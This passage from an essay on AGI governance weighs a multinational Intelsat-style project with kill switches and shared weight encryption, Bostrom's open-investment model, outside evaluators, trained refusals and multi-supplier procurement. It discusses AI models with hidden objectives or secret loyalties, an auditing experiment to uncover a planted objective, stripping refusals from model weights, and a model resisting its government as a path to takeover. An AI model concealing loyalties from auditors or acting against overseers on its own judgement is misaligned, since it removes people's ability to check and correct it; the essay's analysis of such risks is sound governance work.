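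The major decisions include what aims to give the AI, whether to deploy it and whether to release its weights. Any four of the nine founders could block them, and so could the United States alone. The treaty would have to specify how to count votes, because companies could buy shares but not vote, and the project would sell some shares only later. If the founders held the only votes at first, the United States would have 52 of 67, or about 78%. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the requirement that six founders agree would protect the allies.

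Forethought proposes safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, leaders of all the founders would have access to the kill switches, and nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This arrangement resembles the "strategic balance" of plants in the atomic plan of 1946, and it would protect the other founders much better than a promise. But American soldiers could disconnect the switches at data centres in the United States, so the other founders would have to notice the takeover plan and act first. Refusing to supply chipmaking equipment would hurt the United States only slowly, because the chips already in place would keep working.

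Kill switches are also dangerous in careless or hostile hands. If each founder could shut the project down alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake or as blackmail, the project would face a 9% chance of a needless shutdown every year. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce that risk, but it would give a country planning a takeover more time.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on what the allies had to offer. Satellites were of little use without ground stations in other countries, so the United States still needed foreign consent when it renegotiated the terms. Forethought's draft treaty would set permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. By then, a country that controlled AGI might need nothing from its partners, so those partners would have to secure their powers at the start, while the United States still wanted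 their chips, money and researchers.

A reader of the online version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project. Forethought accepts that more participants could make security harder, and that the project might be slow and bureaucratic. It also calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks the United States would refuse a more representative group. China could join later, and every country that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the equity. This makes the plan fairer, but the equity would give those countries no say in how the project used its power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Most people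 would then live under a government whose founders had never asked for their consent.

### Shareholders and evaluators

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a model closer to present arrangements, in which one or more companies would build AGI under rules set by a government, with stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. People and governments around the world could buy shares. According to *Open Global Investment*, an online summary of the model, Bostrom considers it robust because it uses property rights that have been tested in practice, unlike a newly designed international body.

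Foreigners who own part of a project have less reason to sabotage it, which eases the fear that drives an AI race, but shares are a weak check on power. Shareholders can vote out directors only if their shares carry enough votes, and Anthropic's founders have kept a majority in most votes. Shareholders could sue if the company broke its own rules, but if the host government seized the project, they would have to sue that government in its own courts. Bostrom relies on the government to stop a company from seizing power, through regulation or a partnership, so his model protects much less against the government itself. Having several companies would help more than having many shareholders, since rival companies would each have their own AI.

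Outside evaluators can find out what a project is doing, but they usually cannot stop it. METR's staff inside Anthropic can publish a critical report, and if the company locked them out, the public would at least know that something was wrong. A law could make it illegal to deploy a model without the evaluators' approval, but courts and police would still have to enforce that law against a holder that ignored it.

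Evaluators also need enough access to find a secret loyalty. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experiment tested only one planted objective, and a developer who wanted to deceive auditors might hide one better. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who can only talk to a model should not certify its loyalty.

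### Models that refuse

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could once refuse, developers might train it to refuse too. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally required, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

Copies of a model behave alike, so if the model reliably refuses to help a plotter, running a million copies of it won't help either. But someone with the weights can remove the refusals, as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama 2, and the leaders of an AI company could train a second model without them. Trained refusals therefore restrain ordinary users and junior staff much more than they restrain the people at the top, unless outsiders can check which model is running and how the company trained it.

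Someone also has to decide what counts as illegitimate. A company that trains its model to refuse a general's orders imposes its own judgement on the army, which is what the Pentagon complained about. Legislatures could reduce this problem by writing the limits into law. Developers also have to distinguish between refusing to help and resisting, because a model that refuses leaves people to settle the dispute, while one that fought the government on its own judgement would bring about the AI takeover that safety researchers fear.

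Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can control all of them through hidden loyalties. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given supplier has built in a secret loyalty. An army that buys from one supplier then has a 5% chance of being entirely disloyal. If it divides its orders equally among three, that chance falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one part is disloyal rises to 14%. Whether this makes the army safer depends on whether its loyal parts could defeat the disloyal one.
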